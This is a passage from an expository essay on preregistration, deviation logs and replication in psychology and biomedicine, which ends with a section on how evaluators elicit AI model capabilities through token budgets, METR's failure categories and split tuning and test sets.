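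Software engineers kept the two stages but weakened the promise of publication. Empirical Software Engineering's *Registered Reports* describes an arrangement, begun in 2019, in which conferences review the plan and the journal reviews the finished article. Some of these conferences accept exploratory plans. MSR 2023's *Registered Reports* broadly defines a study as exploratory if the researcher has no hypothesis, or has one that may change during the study. Under the rules of SANER 2025, another of the conferences, reviewers also consider how exploratory proposals describe the data set to be explored, if there is one.

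A plan can receive one of two kinds of acceptance. In-principle acceptance works much as it does in psychology. According to ESEIW 2023's *ESEM Registered Reports*, reviewers must agree that the result will be of interest whichever way it turns out, and the journal will publish the study if the researchers follow the protocol or thoroughly justify their deviations. *Continuity acceptance*, as ICSME 2026 defines it, means that the reviewers consider the study relevant and find that "the (initial) methods appear to be appropriate". For exploratory studies, details of the implementation and the analysis after the experiment "may require follow-up checks". The organisers say they will do their best to assign the same reviewers to both stages, but they do not promise publication. At ICSME 2026, only confirmatory studies can receive in-principle acceptance.

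The difference makes sense. Suppose a team wants to build a program that predicts which parts of a company's code contain faults, and expects to redesign it several times. Reviewers can't vouch for a design the team hasn't invented yet. If the program fails, the reviewers will want to know why, and the team can't write that explanation in advance either.

But a team with continuity acceptance still has a reason to make its results look good, since the journal may reject the article. It also has more freedom to shape its results than a team with a fixed protocol, so a promise to publish would reduce bias most in the studies that don't get one. Editors could perhaps promise to publish an exploratory study if the team completes an agreed amount of work and reports everything it tried. This would reward full reporting without requiring reviewers to approve designs they haven't seen.

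Peer Community in Registered Reports, a platform that reviews study plans independently of any journal, grades studies on six levels according to how much the authors could know about their data. At level 6, no data exist yet. At level 3, the authors already have at least some of the data but certify that they have not looked at them. At level 1, they have seen the key variables but have not run any of the registered analyses, and they must take strict precautions such as an extremely demanding statistical threshold. At every level, editors and reviewers judge the plan without knowing the results. Readers learn much more from the grade than from the word "exploratory", although the middle and lower levels depend on the authors' own account of what they have seen.

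### Publishing the exploration itself

Exploratory Reports, continuity acceptance and the six levels are all in use. Other methodologists have gone further and asked researchers to publish the searching they normally leave unreported, but these ideas are still mostly proposals.

In the *eLife* article *Open exploration*, Thompson, Wright and Bissett argue that scientists write as though they had known the right hypothesis from the start, so readers never see the false starts and other laboratories repeat them. They first suggest giving papers separate sections for exploratory methods and results, where authors would describe their pilot studies, their mistaken early hypotheses and how they arrived at the final test. Most registered reports put unplanned analyses after the main test, whereas these sections would explain where the test came from. The authors would still hold the final test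 to the usual strict standards.

The second suggestion covers analyses that would never merit an article. Researchers would place them in a public repository, whatever the outcome, with a permanent identifier so that others could cite them. If the repository held enough of them, someone could survey which combinations of settings people had tried and where the choice made a difference.

*eLife* published the reviewers' comments with the article, and two of the three reviewers were rather negative. One thought separate sections were a poor idea because they "would actually stigmatize the exploratory aspect". The same reviewer saw merit in the repositories but worried that readers could not tell a real negative result from a badly run experiment, and so might abandon a promising line of research. Another reviewer, Micheal de Barra, noted that many articles already label their exploratory results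 and that researchers already use repositories for data that do not merit a publication. Thompson and colleagues agreed that their ideas were not entirely new. They replied that researchers now share negative results only by word of mouth, so nobody can evaluate them. This seems a fair answer, since a badly documented failure in a repository is easier to examine than a rumour. They said little about stigma, beyond hoping that people would come to appreciate exploration more.

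Pilot studies are the most common kind of hidden exploration. A researcher runs a small version of her study to check whether people understand the instructions, the equipment works and the measures show any variation. *A call for greater transparency in piloting*, by Handley-Miner, Bochynska and colleagues, cites a survey of 135 psychologists, most of whom said they pilot at least 80% of their studies, though people who care about piloting may have been more likely to answer. The standard publication manual for psychologists mentions pilots once in 446 pages and gives no advice on reporting them.

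A researcher can use pilots to select a result without touching the registered analysis. Handley-Miner and colleagues give the example of a study on how short videos affect mood. Suppose the researcher pilots ten videos whose true effects are to lower mood by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points, for an average of 5.5. She keeps the three strongest for her main study, registers a flawless plan and recruits new participants. She should find an average drop of about 9 points, and so should anyone who repeats her study with those three videos.

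Her p-value is sound, and these three videos do lower people's mood by about 9 points, but it is false that short videos in general do so. She selected the videos before she wrote the plan, so only a report of the pilot would reveal this, not the registration or the replication.

Handley-Miner and colleagues want the field to develop simple templates for reporting pilots, and want journals to state what they expect. Until then, they ask authors to say whether they ran any pilots and what they changed as a result, and to share the materials and data. Their sample statement describes a researcher who tried 24 short stories on 32 people and kept 16, using rules about how clear, unfamiliar and disgusting the stories were. She left her main outcome measure out of the pilot, so she could not have chosen stories because they gave the result she wanted. Knowing this gives readers much less reason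 to discount the main study. A task force is working on the templates, but reporting pilots is far from standard. Some psychologists in the survey mentioned the fear that readers would think less of their studies as a possible obstacle.

### Keeping a running log

A report written at the end of a study still depends on the researcher's memory and on what she then thinks is worth mentioning. Dirnagl (2020), in *Preregistration of exploratory research*, proposed that researchers keep a record as they work. Most published research in his field, biomedicine, is exploratory, and he complains that scientists there often claim to have discovered and confirmed something in a single experiment. He compares them with the explorers who told their sovereigns where they meant to go, mapped their whole journey, including the disasters, and sent reports home on the way.

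A researcher who followed his scheme would first write down her core question, perhaps as a suspected biological mechanism. She would add tentative rules for planning her experiments and analyses, based on pilot data or published work. She could register this document or submit it for stage 1 review. Reviewers might then point out a weak method or a relevant study she had overlooked, which could save money and animals.

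Once the work began, the researcher would keep a log alongside the registered plan and update it whenever new data came in or she decided what to do next. The log would record why she kept or left out data, and which lines of work failed. Reviewers and readers would later have access to it.

Suppose she wants to know whether a drug protects nerve cells. She might record in her log that the planned dose had no effect, that she doubled it after reading a colleague's paper, and that she then discarded four contaminated cultures before finding out which of them had received the drug. In an ordinary article, she might report only the higher dose and the final number of cultures. A reader of the log can see that the successful dose was the second one she tried, which is a reason for some caution. The reader can also see that discarding the cultures probably did not bias the result, since she could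 not have picked them to suit it.

Dirnagl would let a researcher change the main outcome partway through a study, as long as the researcher did so openly. He thinks such changes would lose their stigma if reviewers and readers could see them as they happen. He expects exploratory work to produce many false positives and inflated effects, and wants confirmatory studies to weed them out. He does not claim that the log makes an exploratory study confirmatory.

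Dirnagl himself raises the objection that a researcher could log only some of her experiments. He replies that researchers who do this would miss the advice they might have received before the study began. He adds that keeping a log makes researchers, particularly those tempted to be selective, more aware of the limits of exploratory work.

The first reply doesn't address the objection very well. A researcher receives the advice at stage 1, before she has anything to log, so she can take it and still leave whatever she likes out of the log later. The reply works only against someone who runs the experiments first and registers them afterwards. The second reply may well be true of people who mean to be honest, but it gives a dishonest researcher no reason to change.

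A better defence is that a log guards against mistakes of memory. An entry dated the day the researcher doubled the dose corrects her recollection as well as the reader's impression. To deceive readers, she has to leave out entries deliberately, whereas in an ordinary article she can omit the failed dose without thinking about it.

Omissions from the log matter most when a reader uses the number of analyses to set an upper limit on the probability that chance alone would produce a result as strong as the best one. If her log shows 10 analyses and the best has p = 0.004, that limit is 10 × 0.004, or 4%. If she ran 30 more and left them out, the limit is really 16%. So when an effect is modest, a reader should not treat the number of entries as a full count. But an entry showing that she discarded the cultures before she knew which had received the drug is still useful if other entries are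 missing, provided that someone can verify its date.

Dirnagl suggests *rolling review*, an idea he takes from Chambers and Tzavella, in which reviewers follow the log while the work is going on. Chambers and Tzavella themselves describe a stronger version. Researchers would keep their plans, code and data in a shared online space, where reviewers would comment on each new step and approve it. With each approval, the editor would extend the in-principle acceptance to cover the next step. This would restore the promise to publish that exploratory studies lose under continuity acceptance. It would also make selective logging riskier, because reviewers who had seen an experiment could ask about it if it was missing from the log.

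Dirnagl calls his log a variant of the "incremental registrations" that several journals already accept, but he reports no trial of the full scheme, and Chambers and Tzavella present theirs as a possibility for the future. Reviewers' time is likely to be the obstacle. Stage 1 review of a single plan usually takes several months, and Chambers and Tzavella are thinking of fields such as virology, where one result often leads to the next experiment within days. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly 900 scientists joined a network for reviewing registered reports on the disease. The network asked them to return comments within 24 to 48 hours of agreeing to review. Even then, the participating journals aimed to finish a first round of review in seven days.

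## Deviations from a registered plan

A *deviation* is any difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did. The term covers both corrected typing errors and new main outcomes, so the number of deviations in a study is a poor guide to how far readers should trust it. Researchers need the editor's approval to change the plan for a registered report, but they can change the plan for an ordinary preregistered study whenever they like, and readers depend on them to disclose it. A *deviation log* is a dated list of these changes, with the reason for each one, what the researchers knew when they made it, and how it probably affected the result.

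### Reasons for changing a plan

*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) sorts the reasons for deviating into five classes. The simplest is an unforeseen event, such as too few people volunteering for a study. The Center for Open Science regards this as often harmless if the researchers report how hard they tried to recruit. Another class is an error in the plan, as when a researcher pastes in the same analysis twice instead of describing two different ones. A third is missing information, as when a plan promises to account for parents' education but doesn't explain how to combine the mother's with the father's.

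The other two classes concern things the researcher took for granted. In one, a statistical assumption turns out to be false. For example, Student's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, assumes that the scores in both groups are equally spread out. If they aren't, she can switch to Welch's t-test, which doesn't need that assumption. In the other, an *auxiliary hypothesis* fails. This is something other than the main hypothesis that has to be true for the test to work. In the self-esteem study, it was that all five items of the questionnaire measured the same thing. In the chemistry test, it was that the model would put its answers inside the brackets.

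Lakens judges each deviation by its effects rather than treating all deviations as faults. He asks whether it raised or lowered the severity of the test, which is the test's chance of exposing a false claim, and whether it made the inference more valid. A deviation can improve one and reduce the other.

If the smaller of two groups has the more widely spread scores, Student's test gives false positives more than 5% of the time, so switching to Welch's test improves both severity and validity. But if the researcher ran both tests and chose Welch's because only that one was significant, the switch lowers severity, even though the reported change is the same.

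How much a change in sample size matters also depends on the claim. If fewer people volunteer than planned, the risk of a false positive stays at 5%, but the study is more likely to miss a real effect, so it gives weaker support to a claim that there is no effect. Recruiting extra people is harmless if the researcher decides to do it before seeing any results. If she does it because the first test found no significant effect, the false-positive rate rises, as Simmons and colleagues showed.

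### A template for reporting deviations

Readers therefore need to know why and when a researcher changed her plan, as well as what she changed. In *Best Laid Plans* (2024), the psychologists Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton offer a table for this purpose, with one row for each deviation. Authors first choose from three menus:

- *Type* is the part of the study that changed. There are ten options, including the hypotheses, the sample size, the exclusion criteria and the analysis.
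- *Reason* has six options: an oversight in the plan, an error in collecting or documenting data, data that make the plan impossible or inappropriate, new knowledge, a reviewer's or editor's suggestion, and a misunderstanding among the authors.
- *Timing* has five options, which run from before data collection to after the results of the planned analysis are known.

Three written fields follow. The authors quote the original wording of the plan, describe what they did instead, and explain how the change might affect a reader's view of the findings. Willroth and Atherton fill in a row for one of their own studies, which measured how people change with age. In shortened form it reads:

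| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Variables |
| Reason | Miscommunication |
| Timing | After data access |
| Original wording | Subtract 26, the age of the youngest participant at the first assessment, from each person's age and divide by 10, so that the results show change per decade |
| Description of the deviation | The authors subtracted 26 but did not divide by 10, because they had misunderstood one another when they wrote the plan |
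| Impact on the reader | Small. They corrected the mistake before they knew any results, and dividing by 10 would change only the units |

The last entry is the most useful because a reader can check that dividing every age by 10 cannot make an effect significant or reverse its direction.

A separate part of the table covers *unregistered steps*, choices that the plan left open. In another study, the plan sorted counties into three levels of rurality but did not state whether to treat these as points on a scale or as separate groups. One author analysed the data as a scale before realising that the team had meant to use groups. The team made the final choice after seeing results, which is the riskiest time to make it, so they reported both versions. Both gave the same significant effects, in the same directions.

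Willroth and Atherton consider a deviation justified if the study cannot go ahead without it or if it clearly improves the research. Otherwise, they recommend keeping the planned analysis as the main one and adding the alternative beside it. They advise against arbitrary changes that make bias more likely, such as switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test.

Some researchers fear that a long list of deviations will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked journal editors how deviations affect their view of a manuscript, on a scale from 1 (significant negative effect) to 5 (significant positive effect). Deviations that authors disclosed and explained scored 3.3 on average, while those that came to light only during peer review scored 1.3. This is encouraging, but only 34 of the 170 editors emailed gave usable answers, and those 34 preregistered 60% of their own research on average.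 Editors with less interest in preregistration may be less forgiving.

### Recording changes as they happen

A researcher who fills in the deviation table at the end of a study can enter "before results were known" even when that is false, either deliberately or because she misremembers. Willroth and Atherton recommend taking notes throughout the study, but the finished table doesn't show whether the researcher did so.

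Goos (2025), in *Multi-Stage Registration*, proposes that researchers date each change to a plan when they make it. In his example, a researcher called Reggie wants to know whether the effect of a mindfulness-based therapy on burnout depends on how mindful people already are. Reggie registers a sample of 100 and one main analysis. He then recruits 40 extra people, removes 4, and adds comparisons after the main result proves significant. He makes the first two changes before analysing any data, but with an ordinary preregistration, readers have to trust him about the timing.

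Under multi-stage registration, Reggie divides the work into stages such as data collection, data cleaning and hypothesis testing. Before each stage, he registers the current state of the project, including the plan for that stage. During the stage, he enters every deviation in a public logbook, with the date and the reason. He may then revise the plan for later stages. If he logs the extra participants and the exclusions before he registers the final version of the main analysis, that analysis can remain confirmatory. The further comparisons are exploratory because he added them once he knew the main result.

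Under Goos's third rule, a revised test still counts as confirmatory only if the researcher couldn't reliably predict its outcome from the information available. He admits that this is a subjective judgement. The rule also seems too lenient. A researcher who has seen only which of two groups scored higher can't reliably predict whether the difference will be significant. But if she then registers a one-sided test in that direction, she doubles her false-positive rate, as in the simulation by Devezer and colleagues. A safer rule would forbid any information that changes the probability of a significant result when there is no effect.

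A list of deviations written at the end of a study shows what the researcher was willing to disclose. A time-stamped entry also proves that she had written down the change by a certain date, so she cannot have invented the reason later to suit the final result. This proof depends on who controls the dates. Goos suggests using Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, but the owner of a Git repository can rewrite its history, and the dates normally come from her own computer. Goos's claim that nobody can alter the record without deleting the whole repository is therefore too strong. An outside registry gives better protection. PsychArchives' *Update your preregistration* describes one that issues a changed plan as a new version, with its own time stamp and permanent identifier, and keeps the old version. The registry offers this for changes made before the researcher has access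 to the data.

Goos knows of little or no evidence that multi-stage registration works better than the ordinary kind.

### How researchers have behaved

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans between them. Claesen and colleagues had to set aside 11, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing. They compared the research question, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis in the remaining 27 plans with those in the published studies.

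Claesen and colleagues compared 27 studies with their registered plans on six points. Only two studies followed their plans on all six, and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed, and nine of them disclosed none. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12 studies). When asked about these changes, some authors said that reviewers had suggested them, some said that they had made honest mistakes, and some said that the details had seemed too unimportant to report.

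Many of the deviations were small. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an 81st by mistake, and disclosed it. But seven studies used a different statistical model from the registered one, and only four disclosed the change. The audit shows that readers who relied on the badge would usually have been mistaken about what had been registered, though it doesn't show how many findings were wrong because of the deviations.

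*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) compiles the rates from this audit and several others.

| Field | Sample | Share with at least one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Claesen and colleagues) | 27 studies | 93% |
| Psychology (a second audit) | 98 studies | 59% |
| Neuroscience | 92 articles | 84% |
| Trials of exercise for cancer patients | 31 trials | 87% |
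| Gambling research | 20 studies | 65%, undisclosed deviations only |
| Mainly clinical trials | 1,113 studies | 41–75%, changes to outcomes only |

The table cannot be used to rank the fields because the audits counted different things. Heirene and colleagues' gambling audit left out disclosed deviations, so the full rate may be higher than 65%. Van den Akker and colleagues looked only at hypotheses. More than half of the 459 preregistered studies they checked had omitted or added hypotheses, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*.

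Disclosure has not obviously improved since the first preregistration badges. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* used the same method as Claesen and colleagues and found that four articles, 28% of those it checked, either followed their plan or disclosed every deviation. With so few articles, the difference from the earlier audit could easily be due to chance.

### A false claim of registration

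Even prominent advocates of preregistration have made mistakes of this kind. In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published an article by John Protzko, Brian Nosek, Leif Nelson and colleagues. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them, using large samples, preregistration and open materials. Most of the attempts succeeded, and the article argued that such methods make high replicability achievable. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to preregistration from March 2023, had already cited the work's 86% replication figure as evidence that preregistration and similar practices can drastically increase the replication rate.

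The article stated that the researchers had preregistered the analyses for both the individual studies and the project as a whole. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, who led the critique of formal methodology discussed earlier, checked the project's records and found no preregistered plan for the analyses behind the main claim. The project's original question was whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study.

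The journal retracted the article in September 2024. Its editors upheld concerns that the authors had not registered the measures and analyses supporting the title's claim, had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data, and had reported the data and analyses incompletely. The authors agreed to the retraction because their statement about registering the overall project was incorrect, but they disputed the other concerns.

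A dated log would have shown when the main question changed from shrinking effects to replicability, and which replication results the team had seen by then. It could also have listed the measures of replicability they considered, since counting significant replications can give a different impression from comparing the sizes of the original and repeated effects. With such a record, the team could have presented the replication rate as an exploratory finding, and critics would not have had to reconstruct the project's history from its files. The log could not have shown that the methods caused the high rate, because that would have required a comparison group of laboratories working without them.

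### Rubin's objection

Preregistration seems most useful to readers when researchers either follow the plan or disclose their deviations. Rubin argues that a plan that allows deviations no longer helps readers judge how severe a test is, in Mayo's sense, even if the researchers disclose everything. He is referring to well-meant changes that keep a test valid when a sample turns out to be unusual.

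Rubin argues that the advocates' own worry about forking paths also applies to a researcher who is willing to change her plan. She may use Student's test on this sample but would have used Welch's on another, and a third sample might have called for a change that nobody has thought of. Mayo's severity depends on how the whole procedure would perform over many hypothetical repetitions. Rubin concludes that nobody can calculate the error rate without knowing how many different tests those repetitions would include. He accepts that this applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researcher would have been ready to depart from it.

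Lakens suggested that readers can assess a deviation by asking which other analyses would have been defensible and whether those give the same result. Rubin answers that this check covers only the sample at hand, not the changes that other samples would have required.

Another reply applies the principle, which Mayo defended in 2014, that error rates should refer to the experiment the researcher actually ran. If a coin toss decides whether a laboratory uses a precise or an imprecise instrument, the error rate should be that of the instrument it used. By the same logic, a researcher who switched to Welch's test can report the error rate of Welch's test. Rubin objects that a repetition of the new experiment could also produce something unexpected. If the researcher refuses to deviate again, her test will be invalid in some of the repetitions, but if she allows further deviations, the number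 of possible tests is again unknown.

But the number of possible tests is not what determines the error rate. A researcher who runs only one test on each sample has an overall false-positive rate equal to the average of the rates on each path, weighted by how often she takes that path. Suppose she uses Student's test on half of all samples and Welch's on the other half, and each gives 5% false positives on the samples where she uses it. Her overall rate is

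0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05.

With a hundred paths, the false positive rate would still be 5%. Rubin uses the formula for the chance that at least one of several tests gives a false positive, which is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 for two independent tests. That formula applies to a researcher who runs both tests on the same data and accepts whichever is significant. Her rate can also reach 10% when she runs only one test per sample, if she chooses the test's direction to match the effect she has already seen, because the rate on each path is then 10%. The rate therefore depends on whether the information she used to choose a test also made a significant result more likely.

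Rubin is right that readers may be unable to calculate an exact error rate. Checking the spread of the scores may reveal a little about the result, so the error rate on each path may not be exactly 5%, and no one can list all future surprises. But readers can still learn a good deal from a plan. If it names one outcome and the log shows one change, made while the researcher did not know who was in which group, readers can rule out a search through 20 outcomes, which they could not do without the plan.

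Mayo's post *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (August 2026) contains the beginnings of an answer to Rubin, though it does not mention him. She says that a biased search troubles a severe tester because the researcher has done a poor job, in the case at hand, of telling a real effect from a spurious one, not because of how often the method would go wrong in the long run. On this view, Rubin gives too much importance to surprises in samples that nobody has drawn. But Mayo still relies on error probabilities to decide whether the job was done well, so she cannot leave out imagined repetitions altogether.

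Mayo also gives cases in which a search does no harm. The police may search a whole database for someone whose DNA matches a sample from a crime. Although they did not name a suspect in advance, a match is strong evidence if false matches are rare enough. In a database of a million people, with a false-match rate of one in a billion, the chance of any false match is about 0.1%. Mayo once identified the kind of car that had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and supported it, because hardly anything else could have left that shape. For Mayo, preregistration is valuable because it helps make tests severe, so a departure from it is acceptable when the test remains severe. She also sees preregistration as one of the social arrangements that let other people check whether a researcher has misled them or herself.

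Rubin argued in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) that readers can judge how severe a test was without a record of the original plan, as long as the researcher is open about what she did in the end. That would be true if researchers reported everything that mattered, but the audits show how often they don't. The auditors could discover this only by comparing the articles with the plans.

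### How much a log can establish

A log can establish the order of events more easily than anything else, but an entry's date doesn't show what the researcher knew when she wrote it. Suppose a researcher logs that she discarded contaminated cell cultures before she knew which had received the drug. Readers still have to trust her if she kept the list of treatments herself. But if a colleague kept the list and recorded releasing it to her a week after her entry, readers can be fairly sure that her choice did not depend on the result.

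A date on a deviation log doesn't prove that the log is complete. Outsiders can sometimes find an omission by comparing the log with the registered plan and the raw data, but they may be unable to detect an extra analysis that appears in neither the plan nor the data.

A complete and accurate log would also not show whether a change was right. This hardly matters when the researcher reports the registered analysis beside the changed one, as Willroth and Atherton did with rurality, and both lead to the same conclusion. In the chemistry test they lead to different conclusions, because the revised scoring gives a far higher figure. Readers can see from the log that the evaluator changed the scoring after seeing the low figure, which is a reason to check her work, but they have to read the transcripts to find out whether the higher figure is right.

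## How evaluators elicit a model's capabilities

To elicit a model's capabilities, evaluators test it with different combinations of prompt, tools, settings and *scaffold*, the software that runs the model as an agent. Each combination is a *configuration*.

### What evaluators change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A model may score badly because it misreads the instructions or answers in a format that the scoring program can't read, and clearer wording can fix both. Tools help with work that models do unreliably on their own. For example, a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write a short program to do it, if the evaluators let it run one.

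The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and prompts the model for its next step. It also controls how much of the model's earlier work the model can see, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A bad scaffold may make the model fail by cutting off part of the task instructions.

Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

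1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

The figure that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone trying to break into a computer can see which attempt worked, so 89% is the better estimate of the risk. Someone who asks for medical advice ten times usually can't tell which answer is right, so 20% describes her situation better.

Evaluators set a limit on each attempt, usually counted in *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that models read and write. A model that reaches the limit has to stop, and the evaluators normally record a failure. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples, for instance to use its tools properly or to stop refusing. Fine-tuning matters most for a model that outsiders could download or steal, because they could fine-tune it too.

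UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would have.

### How much the budget matters

The clearest recent measurements concern the token budget. In March 2026 UK AISI and the security company Irregular published results from running their private hacking tasks with far higher token limits than usual. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved a further 8% or so of its tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. At the 50-million limit an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average cost, five attempts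 at each of 70 tasks would come to around $3,500 for each configuration tested.

A later analysis, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on these cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Someone comparing two reports could mistake that difference for a sevenfold improvement in the models. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first and shortens the estimated horizon. On one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

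Larger token budgets help much less on some other tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic more tokens than published evaluations typically allow. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
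|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Performance rose little on the two software tests because their typical budgets were already large. When UK AISI instead started at 1 million tokens and increased the budget to 10 million, performance on the same two tests rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference anywhere in the range. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even a flat result like this is specific to their set-up, and that another scaffold might achieve more with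 the same tokens.

Their results also depended heavily on less visible choices. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback from the target computer, but a person working on an unsolved research question has no one to provide it. For the main scores, the evaluators also gave credit if any submission was correct. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so counting only the first or last submission lowered the score considerably.

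### METR's three kinds of failure

Evaluators can't try every configuration, so they need a way to decide which failures are worth fixing. In March 2024, METR published guidelines that set out a procedure, and evaluators still use its vocabulary. The procedure is meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work.

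The evaluators first give the model suitable tools and basic training in following instructions. They then improve the configuration on a tuning set, which METR calls the "dev set", by finding the most important causes of failure and trying to remove them. They stop when they have dealt with every major cause, or when they have dealt with the top five and new ones keep appearing. Next, they run the model on a separate test set, where their response to each failure depends on its type.

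A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Refusals and program crashes are examples. The failure in the chemistry test also counts, since the guidelines list mistakes in simple formatting as spurious. Evaluators should correct spurious failures even if they first appear in the final test. They may patch the fault and let the model continue, fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.

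A *real* failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome such failures on the tuning set but not in the final test.

A *trade-off* is a problem with an easy fix that may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, a model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help with this task but could cause careless mistakes in others. Evaluators can either patch trade-offs in the final test too, or work on them beforehand and count any that remain as failures.

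Deciding which failures are spurious takes judgement. METR suggests calling a failure caused by a model's bad habits spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and it recurs in the same direction. Giving up on a task with most of the budget unused is a spurious failure, but dropping a particular approach too soon counts as a trade-off. Under the guidelines, evaluators should not treat a browsing tool's failure to display a certain web page as a bug, even though it looks like one, because fixing it for one page may do little more than fit the tool to the test. Two careful evaluators could easily disagree about such cases and report different scores.

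The permitted repairs can also inflate a score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and passes 50. The evaluator classes 20 of the failures as spurious, applies a fix that does nothing, and reruns those 20. About 10 will now pass by luck, raising the score from 50 to about 60. Rerunning all 100 tasks would have shown that the fix did nothing. Counting a failure as a success without rerunning the task is even more lenient, since a model that refuses at the first of ten steps hasn't shown that it can do the other nine.

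METR guards mainly against underestimating a model's capabilities. Under its guidelines, evaluators must not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower a score, and a large drop after such changes counts as evidence of gaming. This makes sense if missing a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating a model. The guidelines also provide some protection against overfitting, since they treat a tuning score far above the test score as a warning that the evaluators have fitted the configuration to the tuning tasks.

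Under the guidelines, evaluators should also read every test run that fell short of the best score and explain why it did. An outside reviewer can then check the explanations against the transcripts. The evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team should try to improve it. In a companion protocol from METR, the basic standard for elicitation is that another team could not quickly and predictably raise the score on the test tasks. A second team can check this, unlike a claim to have found the model's maximum.

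METR had not run a full evaluation under the guidelines when it published them, nor had it tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Separate tasks for tuning and measurement

Later guidance pays more attention to recording what evaluators tried. Under UK AISI's checklist for its own researchers, they set a baseline for comparison, run a pilot and report both the changes that worked and those that failed. The checklist treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, because the work is "part science, part craft".

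The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from July 2026, is more specific. The Network brings together nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the European Union, and wrote the document for independent evaluators. It asks them to divide the test items into three sets with no overlap:

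- an exploratory set of perhaps 2–5 items, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at during tuning and which supplies the reported score.

With 100 chemistry questions, an evaluator might use 3 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 25 for the final measurement. She would find the problem with the square brackets on one of the first three and could fix it without touching the 25. But her final measurement would be less precise. If the model gets 70% right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way with 25 questions, compared with 9 points if she used all 100. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more, so someone with thousands of questions can use a smaller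 share for tuning.

Dividing the items is harder for tests of agents. The document formally leaves these tests to other guidance, although it says many of its practices apply to them. An evaluator could divide the 71 short hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues had, but the simulated attack that takes an expert 20 hours is one task with 32 steps. Holding back the later steps wouldn't help much, because the model has to get through the earlier ones to reach them.

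The Network wants evaluators to record every change to a prompt or setting, why they made it, and how it affected the results. They should also list the settings they discarded, keep the full transcripts, and mark each run as debugging, tuning or final measurement. In the chemistry test, an evaluator might record that they moved the answer to the last line because the scoring program was missing correct answers, and that the score on the tuning set rose from 3 to 50 out of 72.

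This resembles the running log that Dirnagl proposed for biomedicine, but it has a large advantage, because an evaluator can measure the effect of most changes by running the same model again with the old prompt. Anyone else with access to the model and the tasks can do the same. A psychologist who changes her exclusion rule can usually rerun the analysis both ways, but if she changes the instructions halfway through an experiment, she has to guess what her participants would have done under the old ones.

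### Telling a broken test from an incapable model

A score of zero may mean that the model can't do the task or that nobody could have done it in that environment. To find out which, evaluators read the transcript, which records what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their output. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) list signs of each in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. Missing programs, refused permissions, lost connections and truncated output suggest a fault in the environment. A model that repeats the same failed command, abandons its own plan or invents facts is more likely to have reached the limit of its ability. They advise checking the environment first, because its faults can make a capable model look incapable.

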